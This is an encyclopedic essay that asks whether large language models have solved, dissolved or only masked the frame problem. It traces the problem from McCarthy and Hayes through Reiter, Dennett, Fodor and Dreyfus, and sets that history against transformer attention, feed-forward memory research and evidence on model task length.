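# Whether large language models have solved, dissolved or only masked the frame problem

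## The frame problem and the three verdicts

The frame problem, in artificial intelligence (AI) and the philosophy of mind, is the problem of how a reasoning system handles what an action leaves unchanged and, more generally, how it finds what is relevant without checking everything it knows. The computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes introduced it in 1969, while trying to describe actions and their results in formal logic. A list of what each action changes supported very few conclusions without a far longer list of what it does not change. Philosophers later used the term for the broader question of how any creature with many beliefs works out which ones to reconsider when something happens.

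The larger question gave critics of AI an argument against the field. In *Cognitive Wheels*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett remarked that some of them were tempted to write AI's obituary with the frame problem as the cause of death. He thought AI deserved credit for discovering the problem, because everyone who wants to explain how thinking works has to face it.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have reopened debate about the frame problem. If a user tells one that a spoon was in a cup and that someone carried the cup into the garden, then asks where the spoon is, the answer will normally be the garden, although no programmer wrote a rule about spoons and cups. Some people conclude that the models have solved the frame problem. Others think the models dissolve it, because the problem never arises for such systems. A third group thinks they only mask it,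 by repeating judgements of relevance that human writers had already made. Which view is right depends in part on which problem is meant, since at least three are called the frame problem.

### The persistence version

The original, narrow problem is about writing things down. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* needs only two rules:

- After Paint(x, c), object x has colour c.
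- After Move(x, p), object x is at position p.

Object A is red and in the house. Someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Two rules describe these actions. Painting an object gives it the new colour, and moving it puts it in the new location. Anybody would conclude that A is now blue and in the garden, but only its location follows from the rules. The first rule makes A blue immediately after the painting, and neither rule specifies an object's colour after a move. Both are consistent with a world in which moving an object turns it green. In classical logic, a conclusion follows only if it holds in every world where the premises hold, so we can't infer from these rules that A is still blue in the garden.

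The obvious repair is to add the missing premises that a moved object keeps its colour and a painted object keeps its position. Logicians call such statements frame axioms, and with these two in place all the expected conclusions follow. But a realistic description needs a separate axiom for each pair of an action and a property it does not affect, which comes close to M times N axioms for M actions and N properties. Twenty actions and fifty properties make 1,000 pairs. If each action changes two properties, 40 pairs need a rule about an effect, and the other 960 need a rule that the property stays the same. In their lecture slides *Actions*, Brachman and Levesque (2005) put the number at twice actions times properties, since a fact can stay true or stay false. Their examples of things that leave an object's colour unchanged include using the phone and electing a new Prime Minister of Canada.

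One would instead like to write a single rule of thumb, known as the common sense law of inertia: assume that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence that it changes it. Classical logic cannot accommodate this rule because it is monotonic, meaning that adding premises never removes a conclusion, whereas a conclusion drawn from a rule of thumb must be withdrawn when an exception turns up. For example, moving an object normally preserves its colour, but not if someone moves it into a pot of paint.

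Researchers therefore built non-monotonic logics, in which a conclusion can lapse when new information arrives. One that the logician Raymond Reiter proposed in 1980 included a "frame default". Vladimir Lifschitz, in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, explains it with three people and a room. Alice is inside, Bob and Carol are outside, and Bob enters. By default, anyone who was inside is still inside and anyone who was outside is still outside, unless this contradicts something else one can derive. Alice therefore stays in and Carol stays out, without an axiom about how Bob's entrance affects either of them. The default is blocked for Bob, because "Bob is still outside" contradicts the rule that a person who enters a room is then in it.

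In working notes from February 1985, McCarthy regarded the narrow problem as essentially solved by reasoning of this kind. He was agreeing with Drew McDermott of Yale University, who a year later co-wrote the best-known counterexample. In *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, Hanks and McDermott (1986) described a living person and someone who loads a gun, waits, and shoots. Facts persist unless something abnormal happens to them, and, following a proposal of McCarthy's, one assumes as few abnormalities as the axioms permit. The intended course of events has one abnormality, in which the shot kills the person. Another course of events also has only one, in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait for no reason, and the shot is harmless. Neither set of abnormalities contains the other, so both count as minimal. A conclusion has to hold in both, so it does not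 follow that the person dies.

The Yale shooting problem showed that assuming as little change as possible is not the same as assuming no change without a cause. As Lifschitz points out, Hanks and McDermott had restated their example with a default about abnormality and never tested Reiter's frame default. The problem therefore did not refute every kind of default reasoning, although many people at the time thought it did. Computer scientists later found that rules in the programming language Prolog correspond closely to Reiter's defaults, and fast solvers built on that connection made the frame default usable in practice.

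Another way out stays within ordinary logic, and it is also due to Reiter. Brachman and Levesque explain it with the property of being broken. (A property that can change over time, such as this one, is a fluent.) First collect every way in which a thing can become broken: somebody drops it and it is fragile, or a bomb explodes next to it. Then collect every way in which it can stop being broken, which here is repair. Now assume that both lists are complete. If a vase was whole and is now broken, one of the two listed causes must have occurred. Read backwards, this means that a whole vase stays whole through any action that is neither of them, and so one statement has done the work of a frame axiom for every other action at once. The pieces combine into a single rule, the successor state axiom:

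F(x, do(a, s)) ≡ P(x, a, s) ∨ (F(x, s) ∧ ¬N(x, a, s))

Here do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing action a in situation s, P stands for the conditions under which a makes F true, and N for those under which a makes F false. F holds after an action if and only if the action made it true, or it held before and the action did not make it false. For example, x has colour c after an action if the action was painting x with c, or if x already had colour c and the action was not painting it another colour. Moving A to the garden is not painting it, so A stays blue. The gun likewise stays loaded, because waiting is not an action that unloads it.

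Fifty properties then need fifty of these rules instead of 960 frame axioms, plus one rule per action stating when that action is possible and a statement that differently named actions are different. Most of the rules are also short, because the length of each grows only with the number of actions that affect its property, and that number is usually small.

The method assumes that the list of what can change each fact is complete. Lespérance, Levesque and Reiter state this assumption openly in *A Situation Calculus Approach to Modeling and Programming Agents*, and they apply the method where it is plausible, to a program that keeps people's appointment schedules. Only two actions in that program can alter a schedule, and its designers know both. In a kitchen, nobody can list everything that might break a cup. The simple form of the rule also assumes that actions have definite effects, and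 it leaves out ramifications, which are indirect effects such as the spoon's moving with the cup. Later work extended the approach to cover them. Taking those extensions into account, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical problem as "more-or-less solved". That seems fair if the claim is limited to people who can specify in advance what causes what.

### The computational version

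A short list of rules can still require a long calculation. *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus* (Thielscher, 1999) makes this distinction: successor state axioms settle how to represent what stays the same, but not how to infer it efficiently. Suppose a program must work out the state of the world after 100 actions, and it applies each of its fifty rules after every action. That takes 5,000 steps, nearly all of which establish that nothing happened. A person carrying a cup across a room does not seem to do this. The computational version of the frame problem is how to work out the effects of an action without having to work through its non-effects.

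Most classical AI programs, which store facts as explicit symbols, handled the frame problem with what McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy. The program updates the entries that an action changed and leaves the rest alone. If the cup has moved, the program overwrites the cup's position. It never visits the entries for the room's temperature, the teapot's colour or thousands of other facts, so they stay as they were, and the time an update takes no longer depends on how much the program has stored.

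A program that assumes an action changes only what its description mentions will miss ramifications, the action's indirect effects. If the program's record places a spoon in the cupboard and doesn't link it to the cup it sits in, the record will still place the spoon in the cupboard after someone moves the cup. In Dennett's example of a late-night snack, he plans to carry a plate of turkey to the table, and such a program would record the turkey as staying behind because the description of carrying the plate doesn't mention it. One can patch the definition of carrying, but then one has to patch it again for the sauce that spills when the plate tilts, and it is unclear where the patching should end. A program that checks for side-effects also needs a way to select which ones to check.

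### The relevance version

Dennett's best-known illustration is a fable about three robots. The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. It finds the battery on a wagon and pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too and blows R1 up. R1 had the information about the bomb but had not deduced that moving the wagon would move the bomb. The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans before it acts. R1D1 has just proved that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and is working on a proof about how often the wheels will turn, when the bomb goes off. The next robot, R2D1, sorts implications into relevant and irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room adding irrelevant implications to a list of things to ignore until it too is destroyed.

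R1 follows the sleeping dog strategy but misses a consequence of its action. R1D1 tries to deduce every consequence. The third robot's failure is the most instructive. It had the relevance test its designers thought it needed, but the test was useless because the robot had to apply it to everything. Dennett asks for a system that really ignores most of what it knows and works with a well-chosen part of it, without searching the whole to find that part.

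More knowledge would not have saved these robots. Dennett imagines R1D1 with perfect estimates of the probability of every effect of its action. It correctly estimates how likely it is that the wheels will make a noise, that no live elephant will be in the room, and that the bomb will remain on the wagon (0.997). The robot would still have to find the estimate about the bomb in time. Dennett therefore denies that the frame problem is just the problem of induction, the problem of how past experience justifies expectations about the future, because a system could have all the right expectations and still be unable to use them.

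The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that the search could not be made small. When a scientist tests a theory, evidence from any field may turn out to matter, so none can safely be ruled out in advance. Fodor held that everyday belief works the same way, and he used the term isotropy for the property that any belief may turn out to bear on any other. His purest example is analogy, which connects two previously unrelated subjects. If anything may matter, a thinker who wants to be sure has no natural place to stop. Fodor therefore described the frame problem as an engineer's version of "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking".

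Fast search answers the worry about speed, but it doesn't explain how a system decides what to search for. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins among billions of pages in a fraction of a second, but someone has to type both words. The puzzle was how a system thinking about bananas comes to look up mandolins without being told to. A solution need not guarantee against oversights, since people often overlook foreseeable consequences too, as any beginner at chess does. One might therefore let a machine stop early and accept some mistakes. Fodor answered that choosing a sensible place to stop already requires a judgement of what is likely to matter.

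Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and an early critic of AI, arrived at a related difficulty from the side of context. What matters about taking a cup out of a cupboard depends on what one is doing. For making tea, it matters that one can now fill the cup, and for cleaning the cupboard, that the shelf underneath is now free. A programmer could write down what is relevant in each context. The program would then have to recognise which context it is in, and it could do so only by picking out the relevant features of the situation, which takes a wider context in which those features count as relevant, and so on without end. Defenders of classical AI expected the regress to bottom out. It does so in chess, where the designer fixes the set of relevant facts in advance, and Dreyfus's point was that everyday life has no such fixed set. (He concluded that for a being at home in its world the problem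 need not occur at all.)

Another of Fodor's arguments challenges the law of inertia, which says that most actions leave most things unchanged. He defines a particle as a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is switched on. Switching off the fridge then changes a property of every particle in the universe. The law therefore holds only relative to a sensible choice of properties, and logic does not supply that choice. Human languages have words for colours and positions but no ordinary word for fridgeons, so a system that learns from human language starts with a vocabulary in which inertia mostly works, without having to choose the properties itself.

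### What a language model is

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training runs the function over a vast quantity of text and adjusts the weights so that it better predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In ordinary use the weights no longer change. The model writes by predicting a token, adding it to the text, and predicting again. It can draw only on what training has left in the weights and on the text in its context window, which is limited in size. A mechanism called attention computes how much each earlier token contributes as the model processes the current one. Many models also write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps before the answer. Reasoning models have had further training to write long ones, mostly by reinforcement learning, which strengthens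 whatever led to outputs that scored well. Engineers do not enter frame axioms or a table of what is relevant in which context at any point in this process.

Classical discussions of the frame problem assumed a robot with a database of explicit, sentence-like facts that it has to revise one by one. They reflected a theory that human thought is inference over such sentences. Some philosophers have argued that the frame problem also arises for neural networks, but the classical argument does not automatically carry over to language models. Whether a language model has anything that functions as the database, or as the process of revising it, is a question of fact about the model.

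### Solved, dissolved or masked

A system has *solved* the frame problem if it faces the demand and meets it reliably, even in unfamiliar cases. Dennett's snack example suggests a test. He would have acted differently if someone had told him that the turkey was poisoned or the plate dirty, and a robot that understands the task should be "surprised" to find the beer glass glued to the shelf. A model that has solved the problem should likewise change its answer when a relevant detail changes and keep it when an irrelevant one does. It will still make mistakes, but they should resemble those of a competent person with the same amount to keep in mind. They should be somewhat more frequent in longer stories, but no more frequent just because a story is odd.

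The frame problem is *dissolved* for a system if, because of how it represents the world, the system never has to work out what an action leaves unchanged. Someone who moves a pin on a wall map needs no rule that the other pins stay where they are, because they stay there anyway and the map remains correct without any inference. If language models work this way, they should never make the errors characteristic of the frame problem, such as losing track of an object's colour when it is moved, or stalling as the number of stored facts grows. A model could still fail because it lacked knowledge or misread the question, but those failures would not be evidence against dissolution.

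Low error rates fit "solved" and "dissolved" equally well, so telling these verdicts apart takes evidence about what happens inside the model. Unlike "solved", "dissolved" is not necessarily praise, since a thermostat does not face the frame problem either. Someone who argues that the problem has dissolved for language models still has to explain why the models do well at tasks that people once thought required a solution.

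The problem is *masked* if the system appears to meet the demand, but only where human texts already contain the answer or something close to it. People have written at length about cups, spoons and wagons, mentioning what mattered and leaving out what did not. A model that reproduces these patterns has borrowed relevance. If that is all it has, it should do worse as the material becomes rarer, even where the reasoning is no harder. And when it fails on a well-known puzzle that has been altered to change the solution, it should often give the answer to the original.

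In the 1970s Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank tried to give programs a stock of stereotyped situations, with their normal features filled in, so that a program could jump to the usual conclusions. Dennett judged that such programs did fairly well while the world kept to the stereotypes, but that they could not recover when it didn't, and behaved like an insect whose fixed routine has misfired. He called the method an attempt to "pre-solve" the frame problems an agent was likely to meet. The charge of masking amounts to saying that language models do the same on a far larger scale, using stereotypes they learn from text in training instead of ones that programmers write.

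The size of the training data makes the charge of masking harder to test. Dennett's fable and the painted object example are widely published, so a model that warns of the bomb on the wagon may only be reproducing the story. Because of this contamination, the presence of test questions or near copies of them in the training data, a correct answer to a famous example is very weak evidence against the charge. The definition of masking is also vague about what counts as "close". Almost any new situation resembles something in print, and defenders of the models can reply that people also handle new cases by their likeness to old ones. The verdict is meaningful only if researchers state beforehand how far a case must be from the training text to count as unfamiliar, and then check whether performance drops on such cases.

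The verdict may differ across the three versions of the problem. There is a good argument that language models dissolve the persistence version, at least as McCarthy and Hayes posed it, because they have no list of axioms that could grow too long. The practical problem of keeping a correct account of a situation through many changes remains, and researchers can count how often a model fails at it.

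As for the computational version of the frame problem, a model does much the same calculation to produce one token from a text of a given length, whether the text is about one moving cup or a house on fire, so it cannot get stuck as R1D1 did. But the length of a reasoning model's chain of thought isn't fixed in advance, so something has to determine when it has considered enough to answer, which is Hamlet's problem in a quite literal form.

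The "masked" verdict is strongest for the relevance version of the frame problem. Facts about what stays the same are few in kind and similar everywhere, so a system might well learn them from text once and for all. Fodor's isotropy and Dreyfus's regress concern cases where the relevant fact is one that nobody has thought to connect to the problem before, and text is by definition least helpful in those cases. One can therefore consistently hold that language models have dissolved the problem of 1969, that they track changes well but imperfectly, and that their sense of what is relevant still depends on connections people have already made.

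## The case that language models solved it

Fodor aimed his argument at computation in general, not just at the programs of his day. He held that, because of isotropy, no computation could be sensitive to everything a thinker knows and still finish in a reasonable time.

In 2000 Fodor cited the state of the technology in support of this view. He complained, as Shea (2024) recalls in *Concepts at the Interface*, that nobody had built a machine that could translate everyday English into everyday Italian or summarise a text. Language models now do both. If the frame problem stopped earlier machines, this success suggests that something has removed the obstacle. Shea does not draw that conclusion. He agrees that all kinds of background knowledge can matter to the translation of a sentence, but he thinks neural networks largely avoid the frame problem because statistical generalisation proved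 much more powerful than people expected. Anyone who claims that language models solved the problem therefore has to go beyond listing their successes and identify something in them that does what Fodor thought impossible. The best candidate is attention.

### Attention as an answer to isotropy

Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models, in 2017. A transformer represents each token in the text by a vector, a long list of numbers that it updates layer by layer. In an attention step it multiplies this vector by three matrices, which it learned in training, to get three further vectors called the query, the key and the value. It then compares the query of the current token with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, and uses the results to take a weighted average of their values:

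Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values of all the tokens. The product QKᵀ gives a score for each pair of tokens, which is large when the query and the key point in similar directions. Dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key, stops the scores from growing as d increases. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the weights are positive and add up to one.

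Suppose a model has processed a description of the room in Dennett's fable and reaches the word "wagon" in a plan to pull the wagon out. For simplicity, suppose there are only three earlier words, "bomb", "walls" and "lamp", with scores of 2, 0 and 0. Since e² is about 7.39 and e⁰ is 1, the total is about 9.39 and the weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The model adds the weighted average to the vector for "wagon", which then carries much information about the bomb and a little about the walls and the lamp.

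This comes close to what Fodor said a feasible computation could not do. Softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero, so no word in the context is ruled out in advance, and any word can affect how the model processes any later one. Each layer has many attention heads, which are copies of the mechanism with their own matrices, so different heads can pick up different connections between the same words.

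R2D1, the third robot in the fable, also examined every item, but it was slower because it had to deduce each implication and then judge it. An attention score takes one short calculation, and the hardware does huge numbers of them at once. Dennett wanted a system that doesn't check everything, and attention still checks everything in the context. Defenders of attention can answer that this requirement only made sense while checking was slow. That answer is reasonable as long as checking stays fast, which depends on how much there is to check.

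Comparing each token in a text of n tokens with itself and every earlier token takes n(n + 1)/2 comparisons. Each head of each layer therefore computes about 500,000 scores for 1,000 tokens and about 5 billion for 100,000, and doubling the text roughly quadruples the work. That is a lot of computation, but it doesn't grow fast enough to make the calculation hopeless. By contrast, a system that considered every possible combination of just 50 beliefs would have to check more than 10¹⁵ combinations.

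Comparing pairs is narrower than weighing the evidence as a whole. One of Shea's examples is the conclusion that human activity has caused most of the warming since industrialisation, which people reach by considering many data, models and arguments together. Later layers work on the results of earlier ones, so comparisons of pairs can build up into something wider, but the formula does not guarantee that the overall judgement is sound.

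Long texts cause another difficulty. If the number of irrelevant words, each with a score of 0, rises from two to 1,000, the bomb's weight falls from 0.79 to less than 0.01. To restore that weight, the bomb's score would have to rise from 2 to about 8.2. A model can learn to produce such scores, but the longer the text, the larger the gap it needs between the scores of relevant and irrelevant words.

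A high weight also does not mean that an item is relevant. The weights always add up to one, so if the context contains nothing useful, the model still spreads all of its attention over useless items. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe the weights as reflecting contextual relevance, and give the example of a model connecting "it" with "class" in "The student chose the class because it was easy". But the formula does not explain why "class" should get a higher score than "student", which depends entirely on the vectors and matrices that training has produced.

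Machery (2026) makes a similar objection in a review of Shea's *Concepts at the Interface*. Shea suggests that people find relevant considerations partly by changing which representations count as similar in an internal space. Machery replies that similarity is not relevance, and that changing the similarities helps only if one changes them in a relevant way, which may just be the frame problem again. He is writing about human thought, but an attention score also measures similarity, so the objection applies to language models too.

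One can reply that training changes the matrices, which start out random, in whatever direction improves the model's predictions. A model predicts what follows "because it was easy" better if it has linked "it" to the class, so training strengthens that link, and nobody has to supply a theory of relevance. This is a good reply for connections that help to predict a lot of text, but it offers much less assurance about those that would have improved few or no predictions in training.

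### Background knowledge without a search

Attention covers only what is already in the context, but Fodor's problem concerned everything a thinker knows. In Shea's example, deforestation in Borneo turns out to be relevant to someone's choice of breakfast, because the margarine may contain unsustainable palm oil. A user who asks a model for breakfast ideas probably won't have mentioned Borneo. Engineers couldn't put all the training text into the context either, because with a trillion tokens attention would have to compare about 5 × 10²³ pairs. The model therefore has to get the fact about palm oil from its weights.

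Geva, Schuster, Berant and colleagues proposed an account of how this happens in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2021). Between its attention steps, a transformer passes each token's vector x through a feed-forward layer, which one can write as:

FF(x) = f(xKᵀ) V

The function f is simple, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The formula resembles attention, except that K and V are fixed weights, whereas attention computes its keys and values from the context. On this account, each key detects a pattern in the text so far, and its value makes certain next words more likely.

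Geva and colleagues examined a model with 16 layers and 4,096 key-value pairs in each. They took a sample of keys, found the training passages that activated each one most strongly, and asked people to look for patterns in them. The readers found at least one pattern for every key in the sample. One key responded to passages about the military that ended in "base" or "bases", and another to passages about television shows. Hundreds of keys in a layer were typically active at once, and in at least two thirds of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual pair.

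If this is right, a model brings in background knowledge without searching for it. The layer compares the current vector with all its keys in one matrix multiplication, which takes the same time whichever keys turn out to matter. Shea argues more generally that neural networks store what they have learned across the whole pattern of weights rather than as separate records, so they have nothing to retrieve before they respond. (Geva and colleagues use "memory" to mean a link between a pattern and a prediction, not a sentence the model could retrieve and inspect.) But most of the patterns they found were of wording and topic, in a model that is very small by current standards. Such patterns explain how a text about soldiers makes certain words more likely, but they don't show whether a model will also connect distant topics, such as breakfast and Borneo.

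Borro, Riddle and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Common-Sense Heuristics*, used a language model's background knowledge to carry out household tasks in a simulated home with around 450 objects and over 14,000 relations between them. Most planning programs treat "key" as an arbitrary label, whereas a language model is likely to infer that a key could open a door or a chest. They had GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, choose actions one at a time in ten tasks, with 50 attempts at each. It succeeded in 41 per cent of attempts, and in 69 per cent when guided by a rough plan it had written itself.

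However, the set-up handled much of the frame problem for the model. The simulator recorded what each action changed, and the program showed the model every available action, in lists of up to a hundred. The model therefore had to recognise a useful action, but not come up with one itself.

Writing a chain of thought lets a model partly get around the limits of its context. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, describes this in Antikythera's *Generality*, a chapter of his book *What Is Intelligence?*. Given time, a model can produce intermediate results, plans and speculations, which go into the context window along with the question. A model planning breakfast might write "margarine", which makes "palm oil" more likely, and then "deforestation". Once the text has reached deforestation in Borneo, attention can connect it with everything else in the context. The weights still have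 to make the first step likely. Similarly, people may not think of a fact they know unless something reminds them of it.

### The argument from practice

A person who loses track of what has changed can still answer a short question, but will eventually fail at a long task. The length of the tasks models complete is therefore some evidence of how well they cope with the frame problem.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), this "50% time horizon" was three and a half minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, it was about 12 hours, roughly 200 times as long. In May, METR added an estimate of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

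Such a figure might imply a low error rate per step. If a task has 500 steps and any error ruins it, a worker who completes it half the time must get each step right with a probability of about 0.9986, or roughly one error in 720 steps. A program that forgot an object's colour whenever someone moved it would make errors far more often.

Real tasks are more forgiving because a model can run tests, reread its files and fix mistakes. A long horizon therefore shows that a model and its harness can complete long tasks together, though the model may still often lose track along the way. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and a correction in March 2026 lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent. A 50 per cent success rate is also well below what one would expect of a reliable worker.

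A practical example is Jarred Sumner's July 2026 report on porting Bun, the program he created to run JavaScript code, to the programming language Rust. Porting is close to a pure case of the persistence version of the frame problem, since the code changes throughout while nearly everything the program does has to stay the same. It is also an unusually favourable case, because the old program already defines the correct behaviour. One can run both versions and compare them, and tests can reveal side-effects that nobody foresaw. Most tasks in a kitchen or an office have no such reference to check against.

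### The argument from scale

The writer Scott Alexander argued in 2022 that the remaining errors would go away as models grew. In *My Bet*, on Astral Codex Ten, he returned to two lists of failures that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had published, one for GPT-2 and one, with a co-author, for GPT-3. Alexander gave a newer version of GPT-3 the same prompts, plus a similar new prompt for each in case OpenAI had added the answers to Marcus's. By his marking, the newer model got between five and seven of the nine GPT-2 prompts right, and four and a half of the six GPT-3 prompts.

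Some of these prompts test persistence directly. In one story, the narrator had left some clothes at the dry cleaner's. Asked where they were, the original GPT-3 continued that it had a lot of clothes, while the newer one placed them at the dry cleaner's. In another, the narrator left some keys in a pub and went home. GPT-2 put the keys with an old genie in a tower in England, and the newer GPT-3 wrongly put them in the narrator's purse. The newer GPT-3 answered correctly when Alexander asked a plain question about keys left on a table in a bar. He thought the original wording, "My keys are now", suggested a story in which the keys had moved. That is a fair defence, but it also means the model kept the keys in place only once the text looked like a reasoning question.

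Alexander developed the argument in a second Astral Codex Ten essay. GPT-2 had about a billion parameters and GPT-3 about a hundred billion. Each model did better than its predecessor, and he saw no reason why the improvement had to stop short of human level. Marcus objected that larger models only had more data about how people use sequences of words, and still lacked cognitive models of the world. Alexander thought the brain learns to predict patterns, adds layers of abstraction, and, when it works well, ends up with something that approximates a world model. He doubted that people have world models in any stricter sense. He put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for GPT-3.

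He was less confident than this summary may suggest. He said he was close to 50-50 on whether scale would be enough, and gave a 66 per cent chance that by 2030 a language model based on deep learning would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning. The models he compared also differed in more than size. Marcus's reply refers to InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 with extra training in following instructions, and that training may account for part of the gain.

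A more serious difficulty is that particular errors could disappear whether models had solved the frame problem or only masked it. A model that borrows its relevance judgements from human writing will also make fewer mistakes as it trains on more of that writing. Alexander admits this with the example of ELIZA, a simple early chatbot. Its makers could fix every fault a critic pointed out, and the critic could still be right that it was not intelligent. The decline in errors would support "solved" only if it also occurred in unfamiliar situations.

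### Who holds the view

The claim that language models have solved the frame problem is more often implied than explicitly defended. Neither of Alexander's essays mentions the frame problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, probably comes closest in spirit, but it doesn't mention the problem either. They argue that the leading models perform competently even on novel tasks they weren't trained for, and that this generality is the most important part of general intelligence. Marcus rejected their claim in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*. Researchers have also tested models on the frame problem directly, as in Oka's benchmark, *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025), but testing whether models can answer such questions is not the same as arguing that they have solved the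 problem.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner has made one of the most sustained cases for taking neural networks seriously as models of the mind. In *Moderate Empiricism and Machine Learning*, the opening chapter of his book *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, he argues that deep learning makes it more plausible that rational thought can develop without innate theories or concepts. This claim concerns where knowledge comes from, and one could accept it without any view on how a thinker selects the relevant part of that knowledge. According to *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver* (Words and Objects, 2025), a critical discussion of the book, Buckner credits transformers with helping to solve another old problem for neural networks, how to combine familiar ideas into new ones.

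Agüera y Arcas and Norvig offer a principle that could support the "solved" verdict. They distinguish the criticism that a system fails a test from the criticism that it passes in the wrong way, and they dismiss the second. In their view, passing should be enough, and if it isn't, the test should be improved. Millière and Buckner are more cautious, because a model can do well on a test by exploiting superficial regularities or by having seen the questions, and then fail on trivial variations. Better tests can address that worry. But under Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's principle it doesn't matter how a model gets its answers, and a model that never faces the frame problem could also pass all of those tests.

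## The case that the problem dissolved

In classical discussions of the frame problem, the robot stores what it knows as sentence-like facts. Fodor asked how such a robot's program determines which beliefs to re-evaluate once the robot has begun to act. His question presupposes that the robot has separate beliefs, so it may not arise for a system that doesn't.

The argument for dissolution therefore rests on a claim about how a language model encodes knowledge, and it doesn't require attention to be good at picking out what is relevant. Training gives the model dispositions, which are tendencies to continue a text in one way rather than another. When the cup goes into the garden, the model tends to put the spoon there too, much as an experienced cyclist tends to lean into a bend without looking up a sentence about leaning. On this view, the model has no sentence about the spoon to revise,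 so the problem of choosing which sentences to revise never arises.

### McDermott's plea of innocence

McDermott, who had helped devise the Yale shooting problem, defended AI programs in a 1987 chapter titled "We've Been Framed: Or Why AI Is Innocent of the Frame Problem". Those programs stored facts as explicit symbols, but they could avoid the problem through the sleeping dog strategy, under which a program leaves old entries alone and never has to infer that they still hold. Storing facts as sentences is therefore not enough to produce the persistence version of the frame problem, which arises when a program has to prove, from axioms, what the world is like after each action.

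McCarthy did not accept that logic was at fault. In a draft from that February, he complained that McDermott called logic inefficient without comparing it with anything specific (McCarthy 1987). He set aside whether proofs about what persists are hard to find, but claimed that they need not be long. One of his axioms treats all the local facts about a scene as a single object. When someone paints a block, only the entry for the block's colour changes. Everything else carries over in one step, which is the sleeping dog strategy written in logic.

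If both men were right, the persistence version of the problem depended on a choice of notation, so avoiding it is a smaller achievement than it sounds. Classical programs avoided it decades before language models did, and they still left the spoon in the cupboard. McDermott answered that people make such oversights too. The claim that language models dissolved the frame problem is interesting only if it also covers ramifications and relevance.

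### Dreyfus on why the problem does not occur

Dreyfus made that larger claim, drawing on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who held that people first encounter things as part of what they are doing. A carpenter treats a hammer as something to drive nails with, and inspects it as an object only when something goes wrong. Dreyfus argued that an AI approach built on this view "shows why [the frame problem] doesn't occur", rather than ignoring or solving it (quoted in Physics World's *Why artificial intelligence has brought scientists and philosophers together*).

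Salay's *Why Dreyfus' Frame Problem Argument Cannot Justify Anti-Representational AI* reconstructs Dreyfus's reasoning. Classical AI took from Descartes the idea that a thinker starts with meaningless facts and assigns meanings to them. The thinker must then judge whether an assigned meaning applies in the current situation. Red means stop, for example, but not when a police officer at the scene of an accident waves the traffic through. A driver who works from stored meanings has to decide that the light no longer counts, which starts the regress of contexts again. For Dreyfus, a skilled driver just responds to the whole scene. In his own example, we ignore most of what is in a classroom, but if the room gets too warm, the windows "solicit" us to open them.

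Dreyfus found support in the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, who recorded animals' brain activity as they smelled things. The pattern for an odour lasted only a few days, even when the odour and the experimental conditions stayed the same. Freeman thought the pattern reflected what the smell had come to mean to the animal, and concluded that it didn't represent the odour itself. He described it as an attractor, a state towards which the activity tends to settle. In Dreyfus's account, when a rabbit sniffs a carrot, its brain state is the result of all its past experience with carrots. That experience has changed how the rabbit responds without leaving a list of facts about carrots to search or update.

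The evidence from smell is weaker than Dreyfus needs, because a code can change from week to week and still carry information about the odour. His account also helps least with the hardest part of the frame problem. He conceded that people sometimes have to step back and work out what is relevant, and said that their background familiarity with how things behave lets them do it, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, he did not explain how. A driver may well respond to a police officer without any search, but that explains little about how someone choosing breakfast comes to think of Borneo.

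### Whether a language model meets his conditions

Language models do well on learned responsiveness. Dreyfus held that people store their skills as dispositions to respond to situations, and that simulated neural networks share crucial structural features of this arrangement. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, by Dreyfus and Dreyfus, opens with a remark by David Rumelhart and Donald Norman that information is better thought of as "evoked" than "found". That fairly describes a feed-forward layer, which responds to the current vector without looking anything up.

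Language models also respond to context, which Dreyfus found missing in earlier attempts. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had built robots that reacted directly to their surroundings without a central model of the world. Dreyfus said these robots finessed the frame problem rather than solving it, because they responded only to fixed features and not to changes in what those features meant. A language model treats "duck" differently in a recipe and in a warning, so this objection doesn't apply to it.

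The other conditions are harder to meet. The windows in Dreyfus's classroom matter to people because heat makes them uncomfortable. A model can write that someone should open a window, but it doesn't feel the heat. According to Wikipedia's article *Hubert Dreyfus*, he thought that human-like intelligence would require a body and a social upbringing more or less like ours. A model isn't involved in the classroom either. It receives a written description, and the writer has usually left out what doesn't matter. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus (2007) objected to the simplified "micro-worlds" of early AI on similar grounds, because their designers had fixed the relevant features beforehand.

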